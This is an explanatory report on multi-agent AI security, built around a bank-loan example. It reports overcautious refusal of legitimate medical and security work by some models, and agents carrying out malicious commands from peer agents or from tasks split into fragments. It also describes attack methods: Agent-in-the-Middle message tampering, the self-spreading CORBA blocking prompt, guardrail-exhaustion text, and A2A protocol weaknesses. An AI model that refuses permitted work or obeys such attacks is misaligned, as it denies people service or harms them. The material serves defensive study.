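The first version of the paper tested a single malicious command. Ten models refused it from the user, and eight of those ten obeyed it from a peer agent. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed the user and refused the peer agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the command on all three routes. The current version tested six prompts on each route, combining three forms of the command with two persuasive messages, and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed at least once on every route.

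### What the 100% figure can show

In the current version, one success was enough to count a model as vulnerable. Repeated prompts therefore raise the chance that a model is counted, as fallback models do. If a model refuses each prompt three quarters of the time, and its responses are independent, six prompts give it about an 82% chance of counting as vulnerable. This rule is reasonable for security, because an attacker needs only one success, but it is a poor way to compare senders, because nearly every model already counts as vulnerable to the user.

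Only Llama 4 refused all six prompts from the user. Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all six from the document. By this count, three models support the claim that models obey a peer after refusing through another route, and only Llama 4 supports it when that other route is a human user.

The results for individual models support the claim better than the headline does. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed one of the six prompts from the user but four of the six from the peer agent. The four models that most often refused the user (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4) obeyed about a quarter of the user's prompts and three quarters of the peer's. The other 14 models obeyed the peer slightly less often than the user. Grouping the four models because they obeyed the user least exaggerates the change somewhat, but the effect still seems to be concentrated in the most cautious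 models, which is a problem for a bank that chose its model for its caution.

It is less clear that the sender caused the difference. The command came with pushy language demanding immediate action when it was from the user or the document, while the peer agent sent only the command. The pushy language may have made some models more likely to refuse, in which case the peer's message succeeded because it was plainer. The receiving agent's instructions also differed, because they included a statement that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, which gave it some reason to obey.

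The safety instructions were also minimal. On every route, they amounted to a request to complete tasks "efficiently and securely", with no list of forbidden actions or explanation of which agents could give which orders. A bank's agents would presumably have more detailed instructions, and the experiment can't show how much those would help.

### Orchestrated systems compared with single agents

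A multi-agent system can also carry out a harmful request from a user that a single agent would refuse. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research studied this in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. They used a testing framework called SafeAgents to give harmful tasks from four benchmarks to single agents and multi-agent systems, all running on GPT-4o.

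On RedCode, which tests whether agents will run harmful code, a single agent completed 62.5% of the tasks. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialised sub-agents, completed 83.7%. The other benchmarks don't support a general rule that orchestrators make systems less safe. The table gives the share of harmful tasks each system completed, then the share it refused at the start or partway through.

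| Benchmark | Single agent | Magentic-One | LangGraph with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode: harmful code | 62.5% / 27.6% | 83.7% / 3.6% | 52.8% / 11.9% |
| Agent Security Bench: prompt injection | 81.5% / 6.5% | 92.5% / 3.2% | 75.6% / 23.2% |
| SafeArena: harmful tasks on websites | 46.0% / 20.0% | 33.6% / 30.0% | 16.8% / 58.0% |
| AgentHarm: openly harmful requests | 57.3% / 40.4% | 29.0% / 56.2% | 19.0% / 79.5% |

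On SafeArena and AgentHarm, both orchestrated systems refused more often than the single agent and completed fewer harmful tasks. On RedCode, LangGraph also completed fewer harmful tasks, but it refused less often. It attempted about a third of the tasks and got them wrong. A low completion rate can therefore reflect incompetence, and a bank should not rely on that as a safeguard.

### Three explanations for weaker refusals

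Lupinacci and colleagues infer from their results that models treat peer agents as trustworthy. This is plausible, because the messages an agent receives usually come from peers with a legitimate task, and refusal training may focus on human users. Testing it directly would require sending identical text many times to an agent with the same tools and instructions, changing only the stated sender. Even an agent that tried to judge the sender might lack the information to do so, because A2A may not preserve the identity of whoever originally made a request.

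The second explanation is that a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. In the first version of their paper, Lupinacci and colleagues reported that three models recognised the user's command as malicious and ran it anyway. The researchers attributed this to the available tool and the urgent wording.

Three models later received a much narrower tool, meant only to check whether another computer was responding. The attack through the peer agent then failed every time, because the receiving agent picked out the computer's address and ignored the rest of the message. The attacks through the user and the document still worked. With a different narrow tool that had more powerful options, all three models also carried out the peer's command.

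These results show that tools matter a great deal, but they don't explain why a request would succeed from a peer agent but fail from a user, since the tools were the same for both. With the narrowest tool, the peer was the least dangerous sender. This finding is hard to reconcile with a general rule that models trust peers more, and it strengthens the case for permission checks outside the model.

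A third explanation is that dividing a task hides its purpose. An orchestrator could ask one sub-agent to average nine named months of income for the bakery and another to enter the result as the bakery's typical monthly income. Neither sub-agent would know that the nine months exclude the three worst. Even if each refused every request it recognised as dishonest, the bank would still get a misleading figure.

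Arora and colleagues asked two systems to create a web forum attacking an actor. In Magentic-One, the orchestrator gave its web-browsing agent one small step at a time, such as clicking a button, and the agent complied. In LangGraph, the web-browsing agent received the whole task and refused.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more systematically in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They kept the tasks and the model the same and changed how the agents divided the work. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed.

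| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Coding (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Orchestrator and two specialists | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Fully connected specialists | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

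In the browser tests, splitting the work between two specialists nearly quadrupled the harmful completions. The orchestrator and specialists also did slightly better than a single agent on legitimate tasks, so a bank that tested only performance would see an improvement. The desktop percentages are less certain, because 4.5% of 44 tasks is only two.

The chain did worst at coding. Its agents worked in the usual order of design, coding, review and testing, and Hagag and colleagues suggest that this order made a harmful request look like an ordinary specification to the later agents. A request on a bank's standard internal form might look just as routine.

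Giving every agent the full record of actions and reasoning did not reduce harmful completions. In the browser tests with an orchestrator and four specialists, the rate was almost unchanged, at 33% with the record and 31% without it. In the coding tests, it rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. Agents may still be complying only because the harmful purpose is hidden from them, since a record of small steps may not make that purpose obvious. But the results suggest that a shared log alone won't make a bank's agents notice a harmful request.

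The explanation also doesn't apply to the peer-agent experiment, because the receiving agent saw the complete malicious command. Trust in a peer and a divided task are separate weaknesses, and a system could have both.

### Refusals that the system ignores

Sometimes one agent refuses a task and the rest of the system completes it anyway. Arora and colleagues describe a LangGraph run in which one sub-agent declined a harmful task. The orchestrator then gave the full task to another sub-agent, which completed it.

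GPT-4.1 was also used to classify which agent objected in each run and whether the objection stopped the work. In Magentic-One's RedCode runs, the system ignored a sub-agent's refusal 4.7% of the time and the planning agent's refusal 3.7% of the time. In 79% of runs, no agent refused. For this system, getting agents to recognise harm would matter more than enforcing the few refusals they make.

In 43.6% of runs on Agent Security Bench, the planning agent in a system built with OpenAI's agent framework refused, but the system continued anyway. Magentic-One also continued after such refusals because it had no explicit instruction to stop when its planner failed to produce a plan.

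### When extra agents strengthen refusals

Adding agents can also make a system refuse more harmful requests. In the browser tests by Hagag and colleagues, a single GPT-4o agent refused 75% of the harmful tasks while planning, and an orchestrator with one executor refused 94%. One possible reason is that the orchestrator sees the whole request and has to reason about it before any action is taken. The number of harmful tasks completed fell from ten to five, but a difference this small could be partly due to chance.

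The fully connected group also did well in the browser tests, where every agent could see the goal and refuse independently, but it completed only 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent. When all the agents shared a full record, the completion rate for legitimate tasks rose to 98%, while harmful completions stayed low at 8%. The combination didn't carry over to coding, where every multi-agent arrangement completed more harmful tasks than the single agent.

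A second agent can also catch what the planner misses. When Arora and colleagues ran Magentic-One on Qwen3 30B, a smaller open model, the planner stopped none of the AgentHarm tasks, but the sub-agents stopped 82%. On RedCode, the same sub-agents stopped less than 1%. A second agent helps only if it can recognise the harm, and a dishonest income calculation looks much more like an ordinary task than an openly harmful request does.

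### Newer models

Models with stronger safety training are much less likely to complete a harmful task when it is divided among agents. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any arrangement and none of the harmful coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed at most 7% of harmful browser tasks when roles were divided. With two specialists, however, harmful completions rose from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Even the models with stronger safety training became more vulnerable on desktop tasks when an orchestrator simply delegated the work.

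These results are encouraging for a bank that uses a current model, but they concern malicious users, not peer agents. A model that recognises a harmful purpose from fragments might still give too much weight to another agent's request. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which covers 116 papers, also reports little research on threats between agents compared with research on single models.

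Results are hard to compare because most researchers build their own test environments. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared framework that lets researchers change one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed. It scores each agent 0 for refusing, 0.5 for planning harmful steps and 1 for carrying them out. The average across agents measures how far a harmful request spread, which a count of vulnerable models can't do.

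A bank could run a small version of the missing peer-agent test. It could ask the credit-analysis agent to leave out three months of income, sending the same request fifty times in the loan officer's name and fifty times in the intake agent's, and count the refusals under each name.

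## Attacks and accidents that make a system refuse or stall

A multi-agent system can also refuse or stall when it should do the work, either by accident or because of an attack. Most banks and hospitals will probably encounter accidents first, because these can happen without an attacker.

### How often models refuse legitimate requests

Medicine has some of the most detailed recent figures, and they differ enormously between models. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, put eight sets of medical questions to four models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused a substantial share of six of them:

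| Question set | Questions | Share that Claude Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA: licensing exams | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA: research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA: specialist exams, text only | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA: specialist exams with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA: images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench: diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Difficulty doesn't explain Claude Fable 5's higher refusal rate. It failed to give a correct answer to 258 MedQA questions, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly. When Claude Fable 5 did answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

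On RareBench, the model refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. When the researchers retried the refused cases without the clinical role in the prompt, the model still refused 90.7% of them. They couldn't determine the cause from outside, and they asked each question only once per prompt. None of the 1,945 refused questions went to another Claude model, although Anthropic's release documentation describes such a fallback. The fallback may simply not have been switched on for the test.

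Other medical tests found almost no refusals. *HealMed* (2026) found them in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers to open-ended questions and in none of Gemini 3 Flash's, though it did not count refusals that included some useful information. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) found none in 1,600 sampled answers, even to potentially hazardous questions. An average across models is therefore of little use to a hospital, which has to test the model it plans to use and retest it after each upgrade.

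Security work produces more refusals because defenders use the same vocabulary as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending live computer systems in an American college competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models, which date from 2024, refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for hardening systems (closing their weak points).

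Stating that the work was authorised seemed to increase refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mention and resent the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models when prompts invoked legal authority.

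This is awkward for a bank, because an agent's standing instructions usually describe its role and authority. Telling the screening agent that it is "authorised to investigate financial crime" could make it refuse more sanctions checks. The bank would have to test the instructions with and without the phrase, since removing the clinical role made little difference for Claude Fable 5.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that mistaken refusals are especially common in complex multi-turn conversations, which resemble an agent's work more closely than a single exam question does. Campbell and colleagues go too far in also arguing that mistaken refusals hinder agents more than people because agents can't rephrase a refused request. An orchestrator can retry the request for them, though this risks getting around refusals that should stand.

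A low refusal rate isn't always a good sign either. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, and the refusal rates ran from under 1% to about 95%. Three of the models also answered nearly all of 15 separate requests that any model should refuse. To measure judgement rather than caution, the researchers used Youden's *J*:

*J* = (share of high-risk prompts that the model refuses) − (share of harmless prompts that it refuses).

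A model that refuses everything or nothing has a *J* score of 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. The high-risk prompts were still framed as research, so a higher score isn't better for every laboratory. A bank could calculate *J* for its own agents from a set of honest and dishonest loan requests.

Comparable figures for lending and payments are hard to find. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a banking model whose developers taught it to answer "I don't know" when the documents it retrieves don't contain the answer. Such examples made up 22% of its training data. This is sensible because an invented answer about a fee could mislead a customer, but the bank also needs to know how often the model says "I don't know" when the documents do contain the answer.

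### Twelve checks in a row

Small rates of over-refusal add up along a series of checks, just as errors do along a chain of agents. Suppose an application has to pass 12 checks, and each independently blocks 1% of legitimate cases by mistake. The share of legitimate cases that stop somewhere is

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%.

To keep the total below 1%, each of the 12 checks could wrongly block no more than about one legitimate case in 1,200, unless their errors overlap. If all 12 blocked the same cases, each could wrongly block 1% and the total would still be 1%. Real systems probably fall between the two. Several guardrails that share a model may all flag the ammonium bicarbonate on the bakery's invoice, but an identity check won't.

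With higher refusal rates, even a two-step task can fail more often than it succeeds. At the rates Campbell and colleagues measured, an agent that had to analyse malicious software and then harden the affected computer would complete both steps only about 37% of the time, assuming independent refusals and no retries. Weidener and colleagues point out that in biological research, a refusal at any step can end an automated series of tasks, even if all the laboratory software works.

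### Altered messages to one agent

An attacker who controls the messages that one agent receives can make a whole system decline to answer. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, call this an Agent-in-the-Middle attack. The attacker's own agent intercepts messages on their way to a victim agent, without altering any agent's model, role or tools. It writes an instruction intended to make the victim refuse, reads the messages that come back in the next round and adjusts the instruction. The victim then sends its refusal to the other agents as an ordinary message.

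The researchers counted an attack as successful when the system's final output was a refusal to help. They tested four sets of science and programming tasks, two frameworks and four arrangements of agents, with every agent running on GPT-4o. Across these 32 combinations, the success rate ranged from 63.8% to 99.3% and exceeded 80% in 23 of them. Averaging the published results for each arrangement gives about 92% for chains, 90% for fully connected groups, 83% for trees and 78% for groups with random links.

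Fully connected groups refused surprisingly often under attack, given that every agent in them can object. The attacker made these groups refuse science questions in 89% to 97% of cases, but made them give a particular wrong answer to the same questions in only 44% to 73%. The agents seem to have been better at disputing a wrong answer than a claim that a question was too risky. The judge model that wrote the final answer from the whole discussion may also have been too ready to accept the refusal.

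Arora and colleagues saw the opposite problem, in which systems carried on after an agent had refused. Both findings can be true, because a single refusal may have little effect on an orchestrator that is trying to finish a task, while an attacker who argues for refusal in every round can persuade the group to refuse.

The attacker must be able to read and change the messages sent to one agent. It must also know what the system is working on, but not which models the agents use or how they are connected. He and colleagues mainly consider agents on different servers, where someone might tap the network between them. Agents that run inside one program have no network connection between them to tap.

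TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, blocks this route if the software checks certificates properly. Someone on the network between the bank and the screening company then can't read the messages or change them unnoticed. But TLS protects each connection separately, so a gateway or message queue that decrypts a message before passing it on, or an intruder who controls one, can still change it. The sending agent could digitally sign its messages, which would expose such changes. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls the sending agent itself.

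None of the 32 combinations involved regulated work, and GPT-4o is more than two years old. In further tests, systems with stronger models resisted the attack better, but the attack was also more effective when the attacking agent used a stronger model. Using a newer model in the bank's agents would therefore help less if the attacker had one too.

### A block that copies itself

CORBA, short for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attacks, doesn't require control of the messages between agents. It starts when one agent reads a malicious prompt, and the agents then pass the prompt on themselves. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, define an agent *a* as blocked from time *t*₀ if it keeps giving the same useless response *R* to the malicious prompt *P*:

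*aᵗ*(*P*) = *R* for every *t* ≥ *t*₀.

The response also serves as a new copy of the prompt. The agent sends it back to itself, which keeps the agent blocked, and to its neighbours, which then do the same. If every agent obeys, the block eventually reaches every agent reachable from the entry point. In a one-way chain, the agents before the entry point would be unaffected, but the paper's agents can exchange messages in both directions, so the block can also travel backwards.

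In practice, some agents don't obey. The researchers measured the share of agents that became blocked and how many turns that share took to peak. They compared CORBA with a simpler injected instruction that told agents to repeat an action and pass the instruction on. The ranges below cover four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Arrangement | Agents blocked: CORBA | Agents blocked: simpler attack | Turns to CORBA's peak |
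|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78–88% | 43–45% | 5.5–6.7 |
| Ring | 85–98% | 47–57% | 4.4–5.5 |
| Tree | 57–92% | 37–52% | 4.9–7.6 |
| Star | 92–98% | 72–82% | 3.7–4.4 |
| Random links | 67–75% | 32–57% | 5.8–6.3 |

The star did worst, probably because its central agent is connected to all the others. This is a concern for a bank that uses a central orchestrator. If the bakery's bank statement contained such a prompt and the intake agent passed it to the orchestrator, the prompt could reach each of the other three agents in one more message.

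CORBA's advantage was less consistent when all the agents shared one conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, it blocked every agent in groups of three and 79% or 92% of agents in groups of ten, depending on the framework. But in groups of five running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in AutoGen, it blocked only 22%, while the simpler attack blocked 74%. Each result averages ten trials on models that are now old, so the exact percentages matter less than the speed.

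Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not help much, because an attacker's instructions can look harmless. A blocked agent keeps using its model, so the bank pays for the stalled work. Agents that wait for one another without a time limit can stall even when there is no attacker, though they cost less while they wait.

### Trapping the guardrail

Attackers can also target guardrails. Many guardrails now use a language model that reads an agent's proposed action and the material behind it, writes an analysis and then gives a verdict, which the agent has to wait for. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) added text to that material that was structured like a safety analysis. The guardrail treated the text as part of its own task and kept analysing for far longer than usual.

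The researchers developed the text against one small open guardrail model, then tried it on others, including models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It made the guardrails' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as normal. The paper presents this as an increase in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, but the researchers measured characters. Six earlier methods, most of which distract a model with an unrelated puzzle or disrupt it with odd strings of text, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%.

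The largest delay came in a multi-agent system built with LangGraph, where a single guardrail check took just over 12 minutes, 148 times as long as normal. On average, malicious text multiplied delay by 8 when it was in messages between agents, by about 10 in tool results and by only 1.6 in the user's instructions. An attacker targeting the bakery loan could therefore expect to cause a longer delay through an uploaded bank statement or a message from the screening company than through the loan officer's instructions.

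The system handled 25 tasks in five fields:

| Field | Average increase in tokens | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 12.3 times | 115.2 times |
| Research from public sources | 7.7 times | 115.8 times |
| Finance | 5.0 times | 40.3 times |
| Software development | 2.3 times | 9.6 times |
| Law | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |

The table shows that severe delays can happen in both fields, but it doesn't establish that hospitals are more than twice as vulnerable as banks. If each field had five tasks and the researchers tried all four entry points on each, the healthcare average comes from only 20 measurements, and the largest accounts for nearly half of that average.

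A slow check also delays agents that never read the malicious text. In one test, four agents shared a guardrail that handled one request at a time. When one agent's material contained the attack, the others waited between 113 and 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work. This slowdown is serious, but much less severe than the total paralysis the paper's abstract describes.

A standard prompt-injection detector failed to filter out the attack text, rating it almost certainly harmless. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also warn that more capable guardrail models may reason for even longer, though their own results on this are mixed. In a test on a shopping website, the attack increased delay 28-fold for GPT-4o-mini but only 7-fold for DeepSeek-R1, which is built for longer reasoning. The text alone didn't work on one guardrail trained to give brief verdicts, so the researchers had to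 force it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only edit a document couldn't do.

### Why a limit doesn't produce a verdict

An obvious response is to limit the guardrail's time or tokens. This stops one document from occupying a shared guardrail for 12 minutes. But the verdict comes after the analysis, so a guardrail that reaches its limit often hasn't given one. If *T* is the time it needs and *L* is the limit, then

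- *T* ≤ *L*: the guardrail allows or blocks the action on its merits.
- *T* > *L*: the software applies a default that someone chose in advance.

An attacker who can push *T* above *L* decides when the default applies. A system that fails open then lets the action through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it, so the attacker can stop legitimate work. Raising *L* gives the guardrail more time, but the attacker can try to use up the extra time too.

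Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both defaults with an agent that carried out ten tasks on a shopping website:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Average check per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail-open | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, fail-closed | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

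Ten tasks are too few to conclude much from the completion rates, but the effects of the defaults are clear. With fail-open, the agent completed a purchase even though ten of its checks had timed out, and it submitted the payment without review. With fail-closed, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions. Fail-open completed more tasks under attack than the system did without an attack, so someone who looked only at completed tasks would prefer it.

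Sending unresolved cases to a person avoids having to block them all or let them all through, but an attacker who submits hundreds of applications could then fill the loan officer's queue instead of the guardrail's. The bank could also choose a different default for each action. Failing closed makes sense before a payment, but letting an agent read another page of a document unchecked is less risky.

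### Telling the attacks apart

All three attacks could leave the bakery's owner with the same message that the bank could not process her application. The bank's staff would see different things, judging from how each attack works:

| Attack | Entry point | How it spreads | What an operator is likely to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-in-the-Middle | The messages sent to one agent | Through the victim's ordinary replies | A plausible refusal at normal speed |
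| CORBA | A prompt that any one agent reads | Agents copy it to their neighbours | Repeated messages, rising costs and no finished work |
| Guardrail attack | Material that the guardrail reads | Through forwarded text and queues at a shared guardrail | Very long checks, timeouts and delays in unrelated cases |

CORBA should be the easiest to notice, since software can count repeated messages without understanding them. The guardrail attack also shows up in ordinary monitoring, but staff could mistake it for an overloaded server and add capacity. That would shorten the queue for a while but leave the document that caused the delay in place. To find it, staff would need to record which document each slow check was reading.

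Agent-in-the-Middle is the hardest to spot because its result looks like an over-refusal. If the screening agent declined to check Jane Smith, the bank's staff might reasonably blame an overcautious model and reword the request. To find the real cause, they would have to compare the message the orchestrator sent with the one the screening agent received, which is in the other company's log.

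## Security weaknesses in the protocols themselves

Tampering with the messages sent to one agent requires an intruder on the network or inside a gateway. The protocol's own rules permit other attacks, which work without an intruder or faulty software. The screening company's agent could follow the A2A specification exactly and still let another customer use information it had received from the bakery's bank.

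The source of a weakness determines who can fix it:

- A specification flaw is a gap in the written rules. Software that obeys every rule still has it, and only the standard's maintainers can close it for everyone.
- An implementation flaw is a mistake in one program, which its developers can correct with an update.
- A configuration flaw is an unsafe setting in a program that works properly. Whoever runs the program can change it the same day.

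These weaknesses can overlap. If the specification makes a login optional, a developer may leave it off by default, and the bank may never turn it on.

### Turning the A2A specification into a map

Lotfi and colleagues looked only for specification flaws. They assumed that all participants obey every rule and switch on every optional protection, such as signed Agent Cards. Their attacker is a properly logged-in client, remote agent or intermediary that sends only permitted messages.

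Their tool, A2ABreak, converts version 1.0 of the specification into a finite-state machine, a map of the conditions an interaction can be in and the moves between them. For example, a task can move from "working" to "input required" when the agent asks a question. The machine is written as

*F* = (*S*, *s*₀, *T*, Σ, *S*_f), with *T* ⊆ *S* × Σ × *G* × *S*.

Here *S* is the set of states, *s*₀ is the starting state, and *S*_f is the set of final states. Each transition in *T* connects two states through an event from Σ if a condition from *G* holds.

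Language models did most of the extraction. One pass collected data types and states, and another sentences containing keywords such as "must", "should" and "may". After merging the two and checking them against the original text, the tool had 929 statements, of which only 283 described a move between states. It built a separate state machine for each of the six stages of an A2A interaction, then joined them and removed duplicates, which reduced 245 transitions to 76, connecting 37 states. People reviewed the results between the main steps.

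The tool then searched the map for missing checks. A weakness had to consist of a path *π* that a fully compliant party can follow, a security goal *ρ* that A2A sets and the path violates, and a missing rule *φ* that would have prevented the violation.

Five runs produced 17 candidates. An automated check discarded one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, found that existing rules already prevented four, and removed one duplicate. The tool's precision before human review was therefore 11 out of 15, or 73.3%. All 11 published weaknesses passed that review, though the reviewers were checking their own tool's work.

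The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that the tool found. With a precision of 11/15, that score requires a recall of 100%:

*F*₁ = 2 × (11/15) × 1 / (11/15 + 1) ≈ 84.6%.

Nobody has a complete list of A2A's weaknesses, so the 100% can only be a share of the candidates that the tool itself proposed, and the tool may have missed some.

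In a test on 14 older protocols whose correct maps are known, the tool recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions when a language model matched differently worded labels. It also produced many transitions that the known maps lack, which the researchers attribute to those maps being less detailed than the specifications. Human reviewers can reject a false weakness caused by an extra transition, but a missing transition can hide a real weakness from them.

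The map seems to help. Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs, and the same checking procedure rejected all nine, mainly because existing rules already prevented them. A full run of A2ABreak cost about $41 in model fees, so the maintainers could afford to repeat it for every new version.

| Stage | Weakness | What it could allow |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims | An agent advertises work it can't do |
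| Discovery | Unclear trust in signing keys | A client trusts a card signed with the wrong party's key |
| Initiation | Context injection between clients | One client draws on another's conversation |
| Execution | Streams that outlast permission | A client keeps receiving updates after losing access |
| Execution | Unprotected pieces of a result | Someone alters a result sent in parts |
| Execution | Conflicting simultaneous access | Conditions change between a check and the action it allowed |
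| Execution | Unverified notification addresses | An agent sends updates to somebody else's server |
| Interruption | Growing authorization | A task obtains wider rights than it started with |
| Interruption | Identity loss across hand-offs | An intermediary collects other people's credentials |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another for ever |
| Interruption | No timeout | An interrupted task never ends |

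Interruption is the smallest stage in the specification, but it contains four of the 11 weaknesses. Most of the weaknesses threaten confidentiality. Three threaten availability: the unverified notification addresses, circular delegation and the missing timeout.

### Context injection between clients

A later check of the loan's guarantor would use the same context, ctx-9, as the owners' screening. A2A binds each task to the client that created it, but contexts have no owner or access requirement of their own.

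Another customer of the screening company could log in under its own name, start a new task and supply ctx-9 as the context. A2A requires the agent to check that a task and its context belong together, but a new task has no earlier context to compare with ctx-9. The agent may therefore accept the request and include the bank's conversation in its model's input when it answers.

As a result, the other customer may learn that Jane Smith used to be called Jane Jones, or how the bank resolved a possible match. That customer's messages also become part of the context, so a false statement in them could affect the guarantor's screening. Task-level checks pass in both cases.

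The attacker has to know the identifier. A long random one is much harder to guess than ctx-9, but identifiers also appear in logs and pass through other agents, and they aren't meant to serve as passwords. A2A allows a screening company to check ownership but doesn't require it, so a company that doesn't check is still compliant. The bank can't tell from an Agent Card whether a company checks.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server bind each context to the client that created it and return an authorization error to any other client. The creator could still authorize others to join. The bank would need that option if its credit and fraud departments used separate logins for the same case.

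### Identity lost along a delegation chain

Because each A2A login covers only one connection, an agent knows which agent called it but not who started the work. With more than two agents, this can turn a request for permission into a way to collect credentials:

1. The loan officer tells the bank's orchestrator to finish the sanctions check.
2. The orchestrator delegates it to the screening agent, using the bank's login. The officer's identity stops there.
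3. The screening agent delegates part of the work to a third company's identity-records agent.
4. That agent needs access to an official register and returns the state "authorization required".
5. The request travels back to the officer, to whom it appears to come from the orchestrator.

A2A gives neither the officer nor the register's operator a way to verify which agent needs the access or how many hand-offs away it is. If the officer obtains a credential and sends it back along the chain, a dishonest screening agent can keep a copy and use it for other purposes. A2A requires agents to protect such credentials, but nobody can enforce this across several hand-offs because the protocol doesn't identify the agent that should receive them.

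The proposed fix is a signed token that records the originator and each hand-off, and any request for authorization would have to include it. The credential would work only for a named recipient that can prove its identity, so a copy would be useless to the screening agent. OAuth already has standards for most of this. But every agent in the chain has to take part, so Lotfi and colleagues want the rule in the protocol rather than in each company's software.

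The token would also reveal which subcontractors the screening company uses. Some suppliers will dislike this, since A2A is meant to let them keep their workings private, but a bank has good reason to want this information.

MCP faces a related problem as agents take on longer jobs. ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a Japanese report on a conference talk in September 2026, covers the plans of MCP co-creator David Soria Parra. He named authentication and authorization among the priorities for the next 12 months and stressed that it must be clear which user an agent is acting for.

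### Skills that nobody has verified

An agent's owner writes the list of skills on its Agent Card. A signature can prove who published the card, but not that the agent has those skills.

A dishonest company could therefore publish a properly signed card for a sanctions-screening agent that does no screening. A bank's orchestrator finds the card, logs in and sends the owners' names and dates of birth. The agent keeps the data and returns a false result of "no confirmed matches". The task is marked as completed, and later agents rely on the result. A rule that checks the task's status and the number of names screened would not catch this, because the agent would invent those fields too.

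Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties attest to agents' skills. An attestation would tie a skill to a particular agent and signing key for a limited time. Clients would keep their own list of trusted attesters, ignore any key address supplied by the agent's card, and require a valid attestation before delegating sensitive work.

It is debatable whether this is a flaw in A2A. A website's security certificate doesn't prove that its owner is honest either, and no message format can guarantee that a company is competent. Even the proposed attestation wouldn't cover how an agent behaves while it runs. Somebody would also have to test the agents and accept liability for mistakes. The gap adds little risk for a bank that vets its screening company and signs a contract with it, but it matters much more if the orchestrator may choose an unfamiliar agent from an open registry.

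The researchers checked their proposals for contexts, identity and skills with formal modelling tools, which search a simplified system for sequences of events that break a rule. The tools found a violation in each model under A2A's existing protections and none once the model included the new rule. This is good evidence that the gaps come from the protocol's rules, but it doesn't show how many deployed systems are exposed. The researchers leave reproducing the attacks in running systems to future work.

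### Circular delegation and the missing timeout

Circular delegation can stop legitimate work without any malicious text. Let *W* contain the pair (*a*, *b*) whenever agent *a* is waiting for agent *b*. The agents are deadlocked if the pairs form a closed loop,

(*a*₁, *a*₂), (*a*₂, *a*₃), …, (*a*ₖ, *a*₁) ∈ *W*,

and none of them will continue without an answer.

In the bakery's case, the screening agent might ask an address-checking agent to confirm where Jane Smith lives. That agent asks the bank's customer-service agent, which forwards the question to the orchestrator handling her loan. But the orchestrator is waiting for the sanctions result before it does anything else on the application, so the loan stalls even though each request was reasonable. Because each agent can identify only its immediate caller, the orchestrator may not detect that the question comes from its own task.

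A2A also sets no time limit for a task that is waiting for input or authorization. Even without a loop, the check can stay open indefinitely if the loan officer who should answer is on holiday. A time limit would also break most deadlocks, because at least one agent would eventually stop waiting.

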